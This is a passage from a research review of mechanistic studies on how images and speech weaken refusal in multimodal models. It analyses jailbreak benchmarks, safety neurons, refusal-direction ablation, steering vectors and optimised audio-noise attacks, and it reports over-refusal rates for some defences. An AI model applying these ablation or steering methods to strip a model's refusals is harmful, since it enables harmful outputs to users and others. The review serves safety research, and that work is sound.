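| Unsafe | 77.6 → 25.5 | 11.8 → 6.8 |

Without DTR, about 650 of the 977 replies to requests with safe pictures contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only about 46 of the 977 harmful. At least 600 replies were therefore harmless despite containing no refusal phrase. They may have described the picture, given safe advice or objected in words missing from the phrase list. DTR reduced the number of replies without a refusal phrase by about 577 but the number of harmful replies by only about 16, so most of the new refusals replaced answers that GPT-4o already considered harmless.

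The paper's main text describes the fall from 66.5% to 7.4% as a reduction in judged harmfulness, but its appendix shows that the figures come from the phrase measure. They are good evidence that DTR makes the model express refusal, which is what DTR's objective rewards, but weak evidence that safe pictures had been causing harmful answers.

Another of the team's experiments shows that different tokens can affect the two measures. Zeroing the lowest-weight tokens made the model refuse more often. Zeroing the highest-weight tokens tended to produce harmless answers that were not refusals, probably because it removed information about what was being requested. Removing parts of an image can therefore lower ASR either by restoring refusal or by removing information the attack needs.

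Weakening every image token equally would test dilution more directly, because the weights would not depend on the refusal direction. Jiang, Liang and colleagues state that equal weights between 0.1 and 0.5 make the model refuse jailbreak requests, but they give no refusal rates. They use one example to show that this weakening can also make the model misread harmless images. Given a picture of a man and a dog in a burning building, the model described a cosy room with a fireplace when the weight was 0.3.

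### A few tokens in a few layers

In *SafePTR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the effect was concentrated in a few layers. They removed the activations of the harmful input, whether image or text, from short runs of layers in three VLMs. Removing them from two to four early-middle layers cut ASR from 67.3% to 4.2%, while removing them from later layers helped little. The sensitive layers were 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, and 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2. If images weakened refusal by taking a share of attention everywhere, the effect should build up across many more layers.

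To find the tokens responsible, they compared each token's activation with that of an added instruction to answer safely and to say "I am sorry" if the content is harmful. They labelled a token harmful if its activation was far enough from the instruction's. They labelled 0.56% to 1.66% of tokens harmful, depending on the model and dataset, while the abstract attributes unsafe behaviour to less than 1% of tokens.

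Their pruning test on LLaVA-1.5-7B gives a larger figure. It removes the most distant tokens in the sensitive layers, separately for the image and the text. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Share of tokens removed | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| 2.5% | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Removing 2.5% of the tokens, about four times the share labelled harmful in this model, left most attacks working. The sharp drop in attack success came between 2.5% and 5%. The added instruction may encourage refusal, but it can't easily explain the drop if it was present at both settings.

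Chen and colleagues restored the removed image tokens after the sensitive layers, using activations from a parallel run without pruning. ASR stayed low, and the MM-Vet score recovered from 24.5 to 32.3. The safety gain persisted even though the later layers could attend to the complete image again, which counts against the idea that the image dilutes attention to the harmful content mainly in those layers.

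What happens in the sensitive layers is less clear. FigStep prints the harmful request in the picture, so pruning might remove the words the model needs to read, and ASR would then fall even if refusal had not recovered. The pruned model scored no lower at reading text in ordinary pictures, but the method chooses different tokens for each picture, so it could still remove the request from FigStep's pictures. Reporting refusal rates alongside ASR would help settle whether refusal recovered.

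### What the picture shows matters more than its presence

Dilution should occur whatever a picture contains, as long as its tokens attract attention. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared picture types across 16 models while keeping the harmful intent and wording strategy matched. An image's presence had little effect on average. The average attack success rate was 34.77% without an image, 36.96% with a blank image and 35.53% with noise. It rose substantially, to 47.73%, with a fake authorisation document that made the request look legitimate.

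An average can hide opposite changes in individual models. Zhang and colleagues found that the same blank canvas made some models more compliant and others stricter. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), even harmful pictures barely affect refusal of openly harmful text in most of the ten models, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate falls from 90.7% to 76.9%. Dilution could still explain the results for models such as LLaVA-1.5, but adding image tokens does not generally cause it.

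Wang, Wang and colleagues also examined attention in Gemma 3 12B, which gave harmful answers to 71.63% of requests with authorisation documents and 64.68% of those with pictures of danger. In matched requests, the activations at the last position diverged most sharply between the two kinds of picture at layer 42. At that layer, the last position attended less to the harm-related words when the picture was an authorisation document, which is consistent with the dilution account.

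But the model also attended less to the image, so the image was not drawing attention away from the harmful words. Since attention weights sum to one, that attention must have gone to other tokens, such as the rest of the prompt or the template. The document may have changed how the model interpreted the request in earlier layers, and this change may have led to the attention pattern at layer 42.

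### Which results are causal

The maps from LLaVA, the shares that Xiao and colleagues report and the measurements on Gemma are all correlational. They show where attention goes when a model complies, but the model may attend differently because it is already heading towards an answer.

DTR and SafePTR intervene on image tokens and give causal evidence that certain ones affect the reply, but neither method changes attention alone. Scaling a token's key changes how much attention it receives, while scaling its value changes what it contributes at the same attention weight. Deleting a token removes its contribution and raises the attention weights of all the others. DTR also chooses its changes by their effect on the refusal direction, so it optimises for a shift towards refusal whether or not attention was the original cause.

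The shift in attention and the shift in activations may also be two descriptions of one process. Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so a change in attention at one layer changes the activations that reach the next. The next layer computes its queries and keys from those activations, so its attention changes too. The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied in text may be an example, since both changes appeared together there.

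Researchers could separate the stages by running the same request with and without an image. In the run with the image, they would replace the last token's attention weights with those from the text-only run and leave every key and value unchanged. If the model then refused, the last token's attention would be a cause of the failure. If it still complied, the image must have changed the representation of the words before the last token attended to them.

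## Which neurons and layers carry safety across text and images

If images weaken refusal by suppressing safety features, a picture should make those features less active. Researchers have looked for them among single neurons, learned features and whole layers. They have found small groups of neurons that refusal of harmful text depends on, and disabling these neurons also weakens refusal of harmful pictures. They have found almost no neurons involved only in refusing harmful pictures.

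### Finding the neurons behind a refusal

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* covers ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A neuron here is one coordinate of the output of an MLP or attention component at one layer, read at the last input position. Each model has about a million neurons.

To narrow the search, the team collected harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and trained a probe on each component at each layer. They kept the roughly 2,000 neurons per model that differed most between the two groups. Every refused request was harmful, so some of these neurons might only track the subject of the request. The team therefore tested up to 500 of them causally, setting one neuron at a time to its average value on harmless requests and measuring how much this lowered the probability that the reply would open with a refusal word. A neuron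 counted as a safety neuron if the drop was clearly larger than for 300 control neurons.

Networks often compensate when one neuron fails, an effect called self-repair, so a single search misses the backup neurons. The team therefore held the confirmed neurons at their average activations on harmless inputs and searched twice more. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the team found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds.

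For text, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Disabling them all lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests and by 2 to 21 points on a separate dataset. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

In some models the neurons mostly control the wording of a refusal. Disabling them in Qwen3.5-9B reduced refusals on the separate dataset by 30.5 points as counted by stock phrases, but by only 7.5 points as judged by GPT-4o. The model largely stopped writing "I cannot" but still declined. In Qwen3-VL-2B the two measures fell by similar amounts, which suggests that its neurons affect the decision to refuse.

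### Almost no separate neurons for pictures

The team repeated the search with 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, each paired with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, so any sign of harm had to come from the picture. It found between zero and nine neurons per model, 40 in total. Disabling them lowered refusal of similar pictures by 3 to 40 points but had little consistent effect on pictures from other sources. The neurons may respond to surface features of the original pictures, because one dataset supplied more than four fifths of the harmful ones.

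The search could also have missed some neurons because it scored each one by its effect on the first word of a standard refusal. A model might instead begin refusing a request that includes an image by describing the image.

The paper does not report how many neurons belong to both sets, and the number would mean little with so few image neurons. A better test of sharing is to disable the text neurons and measure refusal when only the picture is harmful. Doing this with the neutral request lowered refusal of harmful pictures by 20 points on average. In Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered refusal by 32.7 points, compared with 8 points for openly harmful requests. Disabling the image neurons instead raised refusal of harmful pictures in six models and lowered it in two.

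Refusals of images therefore depend partly on neurons that the team identified from text alone. This fits the suppression explanation, in which images weaken a mechanism shared with text. But the team didn't measure whether images make these neurons less active, so the result doesn't show that suppression occurs.

Other researchers report large overlaps. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) finds that about 70% to 80% of safety neurons are the same for risks that come mainly from text and those that come mainly from images. *SafeNexus* (2026) keeps only the neurons identified as safety neurons in every modality, and reports that masking them harms safety more than masking the same number of random neurons. The size of an overlap depends on how strictly a study selects its neurons, so these results don't necessarily contradict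 the ten-model study, and all three studies support some sharing between text and images.

The ten-model study also claims that text safety fits into about five directions in activation space while visual safety needs at least 50. It identified the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs and ablated them in groups of different sizes. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating one image direction lowered refusal of harmful pictures by 30 points, ablating five lowered it by 33, and ablating 50 lowered it by 53. Ablating the same numbers of random directions lowered it by 5, 11 and 25 points. Subtracting these drops leaves effects of 25, 22 and 28 points, so a single direction accounts for nearly all of the measured effect.

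The text result is also uncertain. Ablating up to 100 text directions lowered refusal by at most 5 points more than the random control did. Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals in text models by ablating one direction, so the directions in this test probably missed most of what controls refusal. In three other models, the image effect kept growing as more directions were ablated, up to 50, but those tests had no random controls.

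### Refusal follows readable words

The same team built a benchmark, VISAFE-EVAL, from 472 harmful requests. It combines eight image conditions with three kinds of text: the harmful request, an unrelated benign question, and a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. Some conditions use a picture of the harmful subject, and others use an image of the harmful request printed as text. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged to be refusals.

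| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Benign question, harmful picture | Benign question, printed request | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, printed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.6 | 32.1 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 41.6 | 59.9 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 25.4 | 42.9 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
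| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 24.8 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 10.8 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 5.5 | 19.4 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 8.4 | 18.3 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 17.4 | 32.1 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

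Nine of the ten models refused fewer than 26% of benign questions paired with harmful pictures. The questions had nothing to do with the pictures, so refusing was usually a mistake and the low rates don't indicate a safety failure. Harm in the picture may not have caused the refusals, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of benign questions with a harmful picture and 18.4% with an ordinary photograph.

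The last two columns make a fairer comparison, because the text is identical and the harm comes only from the image. Across models, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% for harmful pictures and from 61.7% to 100% for requests printed in the image, and every model refused the printed requests more often. Printed words pass through the same image encoder and projector as a photograph, so image input doesn't by itself prevent refusal. The team concludes that a model refuses when it can read the harm, because reading turns the image into content that the text-trained safety mechanism already handles.

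Some of the gap probably also arises because printed words state the request exactly, whereas a picture may show only its general subject. The result varies by model. LLaVA-1.5-7B often answered the printed requests that Park and colleagues tested, so being able to read a request doesn't guarantee a refusal.

The small effect of pictures on openly harmful requests, in the first two columns, may be partly due to how the team chose the requests. They kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as text, so the benchmark lacks borderline requests, where an image could more easily change the outcome.

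### Learned features and the missing measurement

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may be spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by learning a large dictionary of directions and describing each activation $z$ as a combination of a few of them:

$$c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}\, c + b_{\text{dec}}$$

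Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, called a feature, and the matching entry of $c$ gives its strength. The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most entries of $c$ at zero. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it or the words it promotes.

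With such a dictionary, researchers could test for suppression directly by comparing how strongly a refusal feature activates on a harmful request with and without an image. No published study seems to have done this for a named refusal feature.

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) identifies one VLM feature that promotes words such as "sorry" and "cannot" and another that recognises harmful content. Steering along either feature changes how safely the model responds. But the paper compares a model before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how a picture affects either feature within one model. *Dr. No* (2026) steers features linked to abstaining, but does so on questions the model cannot answer from the picture. Joad and colleagues found recurring features for harmful requests and prohibited content, but in text models.

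Luo, Yang and colleagues built a much larger dictionary of concept directions for VLMs in *DACO*. They took about 15,000 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words, and matched each with captioned pictures. Each concept's direction is the average activation on its matching captioned pictures minus the average on unrelated ones. They started training a sparse autoencoder from these directions, which also let them label its features by the nearest concept.

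When the team gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a jailbreak prompt about hacking, the strongest features included ones close to "computer system", "violence" and "aggressiveness". The activation evidently represents the subject of the request and some of its tone, but these features may not be the ones that trigger refusal. The dictionary contains a concept named "refusal", but its examples are captions about people, such as "I am currently not speaking to you", so a change in that feature would not be good evidence about the model's own refusals.

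To make replies safer, the team removed features labelled undesirable and strengthened ones labelled desirable. The safety score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on JailBreakV, a set of text and image attacks, rose from 0.543 to 0.841, while its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 9% to 11%. The higher safety score is hard to explain as the return of suppressed refusal. If the model needs its representation of violence to recognise a violent request, removing that representation should make it refuse such requests less often. The score may have risen because of the strengthened features, or because the model no longer represented the harmful subject well enough to write about it.

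Dictionaries trained on text could save work because some already have labelled features, but they may not fit image tokens. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found that image tokens came to resemble text in the later layers of Gemma models but not in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the dictionary's reconstruction error to the projector's training made image tokens fit from the start and roughly tripled the share of active features that matched something visible in the image. They tested objects such as cats and dogs, and it is unknown whether a refusal feature would transfer as well.

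### Layers where the text mechanism does not reach pictures

Earlier work looked for the failure at particular layers. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang et al., 2024) paired 20,531 pictures of subjects such as guns, blood and alcohol with captions and asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful reply for 86.9% of gun captions but only 5.7% of gun pictures. The language model it was built on scored 86.4% on the captions, so training on images had preserved the safety mechanism for text but had not extended it to pictures.

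To find where that mechanism operates, the team instructed the models to apologise when they saw harmful content, then looked for the first layer at which words such as "sorry" gained more probability than any others. Around those layers, blocking attention to the harmful words reduced text safety more than it did elsewhere. The activations for pictures and their captions were not very similar at the same layers. When the team added the caption's average activation to every image token at these layers, the models gave fewer harmful replies to pictures.

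Xu and colleagues conclude that poor alignment between pictures and text misleads the safety layers. However, the activation added in the last experiment carries information from the caption's harmful words. A simpler possible explanation is that the models reacted to those words without representing the picture any better.

Their training method, TGA, is better evidence because it changes how the model represents pictures, pulling their activations towards those of their captions at every layer. The trained model avoided harmful replies to 30.8% of gun pictures, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6, which has the same backbone. The backbone alone avoided them for 52.5% of gun captions, so TGA left much of the gap between pictures and text. These models are also old, and describing a photograph of a beer is a doubtful test of harm.

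In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) blocked layers one group at a time. Attack success rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision. This implies that these layers normally help to prevent harmful answers. The researchers instead suggest that the layers contain pathways for unsafe behaviour, but blocking such pathways should make attacks fail.

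Within LLaVA-OneVision's sensitive layers, bypassing the MLPs raised attack success much more than disrupting attention. This may mean that MLPs matter more for safety, and the ten-model study also found most of its text neurons in MLPs. However, the two disruptions were unequal, because bypassing removed the MLPs' output completely, while the attention test only made attention uniform, so it still passed on an average of the earlier tokens. The paper describes its targets as neurons and channels, but these tests disable whole layers and components.

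Fu and colleagues then removed 256 directions along which activations varied far more for attacks than for ordinary inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 36.3% to 8.7%, while removing random directions left it at 36.1%. The choice of layer mattered much less than the choice of directions. Average attack success was 12.1% when they intervened in early layers, 11.5% in middle layers and 13.8% in late layers. These small differences only weakly support their claim to have found the best layers for repair.

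### Where evidence becomes a verdict

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) traced a safety judgement through three VLMs using pairs of nearly identical inputs. The inputs in a pair differ only in one word of the question, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing, or in one part of the picture, such as the colour of a traffic light. The model has to answer whether the combination of picture and question is safe.

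For each pair the team ran both inputs and saved the residual stream. They ran the unsafe input again, replaced the activations at chosen positions in one layer with those from the safe run, and let the remaining layers continue as normal. If $P_u$ and $P_s$ are the probabilities of a "safe" answer in the original unsafe and safe runs, and $P'$ is the probability after the replacement, then the recovery is

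$$R = \frac{P' - P_u}{P_s - P_u}$$

A value of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the safe run's answer. The team also made the reverse replacement, from the unsafe run into the safe one.

In early layers, replacing the tokens for the edited part of the picture changed the answer, while replacing the last token had almost no effect. The pattern reversed in deeper layers. The team defines the handoff layer as the first layer where replacing the last token gives an average recovery above 0.5. Replacing the last token must eventually change the answer, since the model computes its answer from that token, so the informative result is how early this happens. The pattern fits Chen and colleagues' finding that removing harmful tokens helped mainly in early-middle layers.

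The table gives the handoff layers, counted from zero. For the picture pairs, it also shows how well a simple readout of the last token predicted the model's own verdict at the handoff layer and the correct answer at the final layer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Number of layers | Handoff, edited picture | Handoff, edited word | Predicting the model's verdict | Predicting the correct answer |
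|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 44 | 45 | 0.979 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 18 | 19 | 0.940 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 | 0.995 | 0.78 |

The handoff came at almost the same depth for images and text, which suggests that both feed into a common late stage. At that depth, a direction computed from other pairs also changed the model's classification, so the signal is partly general. This supports the shared mechanism found in the neuron study. However, the task was to classify inputs, and a model might still answer a request that it classifies as unsafe.

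The replacement experiments used only pairs that a model had judged correctly. For pictures, this was 25 of 60 pairs in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B and 15 of 60 in InternVL3-8B. The readout covered all the pairs and predicted both the models' correct verdicts and their mistakes. When a model misjudges a picture, its last token often carries a clear but wrong verdict, so strengthening that signal would reinforce the mistake.

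## What interventions show in speech and omni-modal models

Unlike a photograph, a recording can state a harmful request word for word. If a backbone processes spoken words much as it processes typed ones, a refusal direction computed from text should also control refusals of speech. Foo and Lee (2026) tested this in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* by ablating directions in five audio language models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the model they studied most closely, refusal depended on a direction in the middle and later layers of the backbone, and a direction computed from text had almost the same effect as one computed from speech.

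### Ablating one layer at a time

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from three text benchmarks and turned them into speech with one synthetic voice. They paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, they might pair a request to write malware with one about how incident responders contain it. They generated the harmless requests from templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary commands.

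At each layer they tested, they computed a direction as the difference in means at the last prompt position. They computed the directions from ten categories of harm and tested them on the other four, which contained 238 pairs.

Their measure of refusal is a margin based on the first token of the reply. Let $P_{\text{refuse}}(x)$ be the total probability, after prompt $x$, of a set of tokens that open refusals, such as "Sorry". Let $P_{\text{help}}(x)$ be the total for a set that open helpful answers, such as "Sure". The margin is the natural logarithm of their ratio:

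$$G(x) = \ln \frac{P_{\text{refuse}}(x)}{P_{\text{help}}(x)}$$

For harmful speech, Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin was 6.85, so refusal openings were typically about 940 times as likely as helpful ones. Ablating the direction at layer 16 lowered the average to −0.25, at which a helpful opening is slightly more likely than a refusal.

Arditi and colleagues ablated one direction at every layer, whereas Foo and Lee ablated each layer's own direction separately to find the layers at which the margin depended on it. Foo and Lee also rescaled each activation to its original length, so that shorter activations couldn't explain the result. The table gives the change in the margin on harmful speech.

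| Place of ablation in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 dimensions | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any of the main sites. The effect of the fitted direction was still about half its maximum at layer 26 of 28.

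The audio pathway is still relevant despite the small effect at the projector. When Foo and Lee set the encoder's output to zero in a test on 16 clips, the margin fell by 4.7. They computed the projector's direction by averaging its output over each whole clip. That average could miss the harm in a request, which usually depends on how several words combine. Foo and Lee acknowledge that the audio pathway may contain distributed or nonlinear mechanisms that their test cannot detect.

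### How much of the effect comes from harm

The direction may partly represent the difference between a command and a templated question. Foo and Lee therefore recomputed it using natural harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. The effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. It was still much larger than at layer 8, where the recomputed direction changed the margin by −0.03.

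The style of the prompts probably explains much of that drop. But XSTest's safe requests resemble harmful ones, so a model may already lean towards refusing them, which would also weaken the contrast.

A stricter control makes the smaller figure harder to interpret. Foo and Lee computed directions between pairs of harmless groups that differ in structure but not in harm. Ablating these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average across eight splits, and by 1.89 at most. Ablating the recomputed harm direction had an effect well above that average but within the range of the splits. Foo and Lee call their direction refusal-linked and do not treat it as a pure measure of harmfulness.

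### Exchanging directions between text and speech

Foo and Lee also gave the backbone the same requests as text and computed a second direction. Ablating this text direction at layer 16 while the model processed speech reduced the margin 0.99 times as much as ablating the speech direction did. On text, ablating the speech direction had 0.73 times the effect of ablating the text direction. The two directions overlap substantially, with a cosine similarity of 0.76.

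The recordings were verbatim readings, so shared wording might explain the transfer. Foo and Lee tested the speech direction on 47 clips of paraphrased requests, where it had 75% of its effect on the originals, so exact wording was unnecessary. However, the model could also form an internal transcript of a paraphrase, so this test can't show whether refusal also responds to the sound of the voice.

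They also tried to reverse the ablation. They recorded each request's projection onto the direction at the last position, ablated the direction, and added that single value back at every position. This recovered 95% of the lost margin, while the same procedure with a random direction recovered none. Undoing an ablation should recover some of the margin, but here one number per request was enough. Adding the direction to harmless speech raised its margin by 7.24.

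### Information the model may not use

At layer 8, projections onto the direction separated harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. But ablating the direction there lowered the margin only about one seventieth as much as ablating it at layer 16. Probing layer 8 would therefore have detected the distinction but not shown that refusal depended on it at that layer.

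Later layers might restore what the ablation removes (self-repair). When Foo and Lee ablated the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01. This is consistent with self-repair, but ablating layer 15 alone also has a large effect, which could explain the drop instead.

The same problem affects studies of successful attacks. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that information about risk could still be decoded from the middle layers of audio models even when the models failed to refuse. The researchers conclude that the models recognize the risk and fail at a later stage, but the layer 8 result shows why decodability is not enough to establish this.

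Liao and colleagues' defence uses a detector to read the risk signal in a middle layer and switch on small trained modules, called adapters, in later layers. Across six models, this cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4% but slightly increased over-refusal. The detector and adapters add a new route from risk to refusal, so their success doesn't show what went wrong in the original route.

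### When a lower margin produces a harmful answer

The margin covers only the first token, so Foo and Lee also counted how many refusals became harmful answers after ablation, as judged by a HarmBench classifier. The table shows the model's behaviour before ablation, the change at the most effective or representative layer, and the result.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
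|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

In all five models, the backbone layers had much larger effects than the audio interface. The figure for Audio Flamingo 3 is not directly comparable with the others, because Foo and Lee computed the model's direction from 41 refused requests and tested it on the same ones. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral also refused fewer than 70% of harmful requests, the minimum the study required.

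The margin fell by a similar amount in Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, but the models behaved very differently. Foo and Lee suggest that this is because their margins started at different levels. Subtracting the changes leaves a margin of about 5.4 in Ultravox and 2.2 in DeSTA2.5, so both would still favour a refusal, but Foo and Lee point out that the baseline margins and the changes come from separate runs. Pushing Ultravox's margin below zero and then reading its replies would better test whether the margin controls them.

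Even in Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched the judges' verdicts on only 81% of 180 replies. It matched on 97% of the replies whose margin was more than 3 from zero, and on 70% of replies after ablation, when most margins were close to zero.

Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful request before ablation, so these results show what its refusal of spoken requests depends on when refusal works, but they do not explain why speech might weaken refusal. The contrast between layer 16 and the projector also held for three other synthetic voices, but Foo and Lee did not test human recordings.

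### Why directions from speech seemed useless

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about speech directions. They built spoken versions of harmful benchmarks and rewrote each request into a similar harmless one. A question about making a fake bank statement, for example, became one about obtaining an official statement. They computed two steering vectors from the activations:

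$$v_{\text{safe}} = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}$$

The averages for $v_{\text{refuse}}$ cover only harmful requests. Lin and colleagues added a tenth of either vector to the activations as the model generated its reply. They also tested a third vector, SARSteer, derived from refusal text. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on a spoken version of FigStep.

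| Model | No steering | Adding $v_{\text{safe}}$ | Adding $v_{\text{refuse}}$ | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 10.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 30.0 |

The increase with $v_{\text{safe}}$ is expected from the vector's sign and agrees with Foo and Lee's result. Their direction points from harmless to harmful requests, and removing it weakens refusal. Lin and colleagues' vector points the opposite way, so adding it should also weaken refusal.

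Lin and colleagues instead describe the speech vectors as noisy perturbations. Their own refusal rates argue against this for $v_{\text{safe}}$. They report a balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused:

$$\mathrm{BRR} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{RR}_{\text{harmful}} - \mathrm{RR}_{\text{harmless}}}{2}$$

Solving for the refusal rate on harmful requests shows that adding $v_{\text{safe}}$ lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's rate from 43.6% to 1.6%. Noise could also disrupt refusal, so a random vector of the same length would be a useful control, but a working refusal direction should produce such a large drop when applied in reverse.

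Adding $v_{\text{refuse}}$ should push a model towards refusal, but it increased attack success in four of the five models. The sign does not explain this result, and token position alone is not a good explanation either. Lin and colleagues measured both $v_{\text{refuse}}$ and the SARSteer vector at the last input token and added each during generation, yet the SARSteer vector worked.

Differences in the data may contribute. The team identified refusals by searching replies for a list of phrases, including "avoid" and "it's important to note", which are also common in ordinary instructions. On Qwen2-Audio, 62.0% of replies to harmful requests counted as refusals under this method, while a language-model judge labeled 51.6% as attack successes, so at least 13.6% counted as both. Judge errors may explain some of the overlap, since the judge marked 43 safe replies as unsafe in a human check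 of 500. Wrong labels would weaken $v_{\text{refuse}}$, but they don't easily explain why it increased harmful answers.

The studies also use different metrics. Foo and Lee showed that adding their direction raises the first-token margin, while Lin and colleagues judged complete replies. A vector might make a model more likely to open with a refusal without keeping the rest of the reply safe.

Lin and colleagues instead argue that harmful and harmless speech are too far apart in activation space for steering to work. They cite a similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, which was 0.06 between harmful and harmless speech and 0.67 between harmful and harmless text. This measure subtracts each group's average before comparing relationships among its members, so it cannot measure the distance between the averages, from which the steering vector is derived. Foo and Lee also found nearly perfect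 separation between harmful and harmless speech, but their direction still controlled the margin.

### Steering with refusal text

Lin and colleagues built the SARSteer vector by adding "I cannot assist with that." to the written instruction accompanying each harmful recording, leaving the recording itself unchanged. They then subtracted the average activation without the sentence from the average with it. Foo and Lee's text direction was instead computed by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so SARSteer's success doesn't show that their kind of direction would fail if computed from speech.

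A refusal vector can also affect harmless requests. To limit this, Lin and colleagues applied principal component analysis to harmless spoken requests and removed the first ten components from the vector. If the columns of $U$ are those components, the final vector is

$$v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)v$$

Without this correction, attack success was similar but the balanced refusal rate was lower.

SARSteer caused little over-refusal. With it, Qwen2.5-Omni refused 0.8% of the harmless counterparts of the FigStep requests, Qwen3-Omni refused 1.6% and Voxtral refused 0.8%. With AdaShield, a defensive prompt, the models refused between 54% and 55% of the same requests, though AdaShield reduced attack success more than SARSteer did in all three models.

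SARSteer's safety gains were much smaller in these newer models than in Qwen2-Audio, and they did not always come from more refusals. Refusal of harmful requests, inferred from the balanced rates, rose from 43.6% to 61.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni but fell from 91.6% to 89.6% in Qwen3-Omni and from 43.2% to 39.2% in Voxtral. Attack success still fell by 2 percentage points in Qwen3-Omni and 4 in Voxtral, but with 250 requests that is only 5 and 10 fewer successes, which is weak evidence that the vector restored refusal in those models.

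### Repairing activations after an audio attack

An attacker can also hide noise in the audio. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, added optimised noise to recordings of 246 harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% on LLaMA-Omni, while random noise produced no successes. As with an adversarial soft prompt, an optimiser chose the noise for its effect, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary speech.

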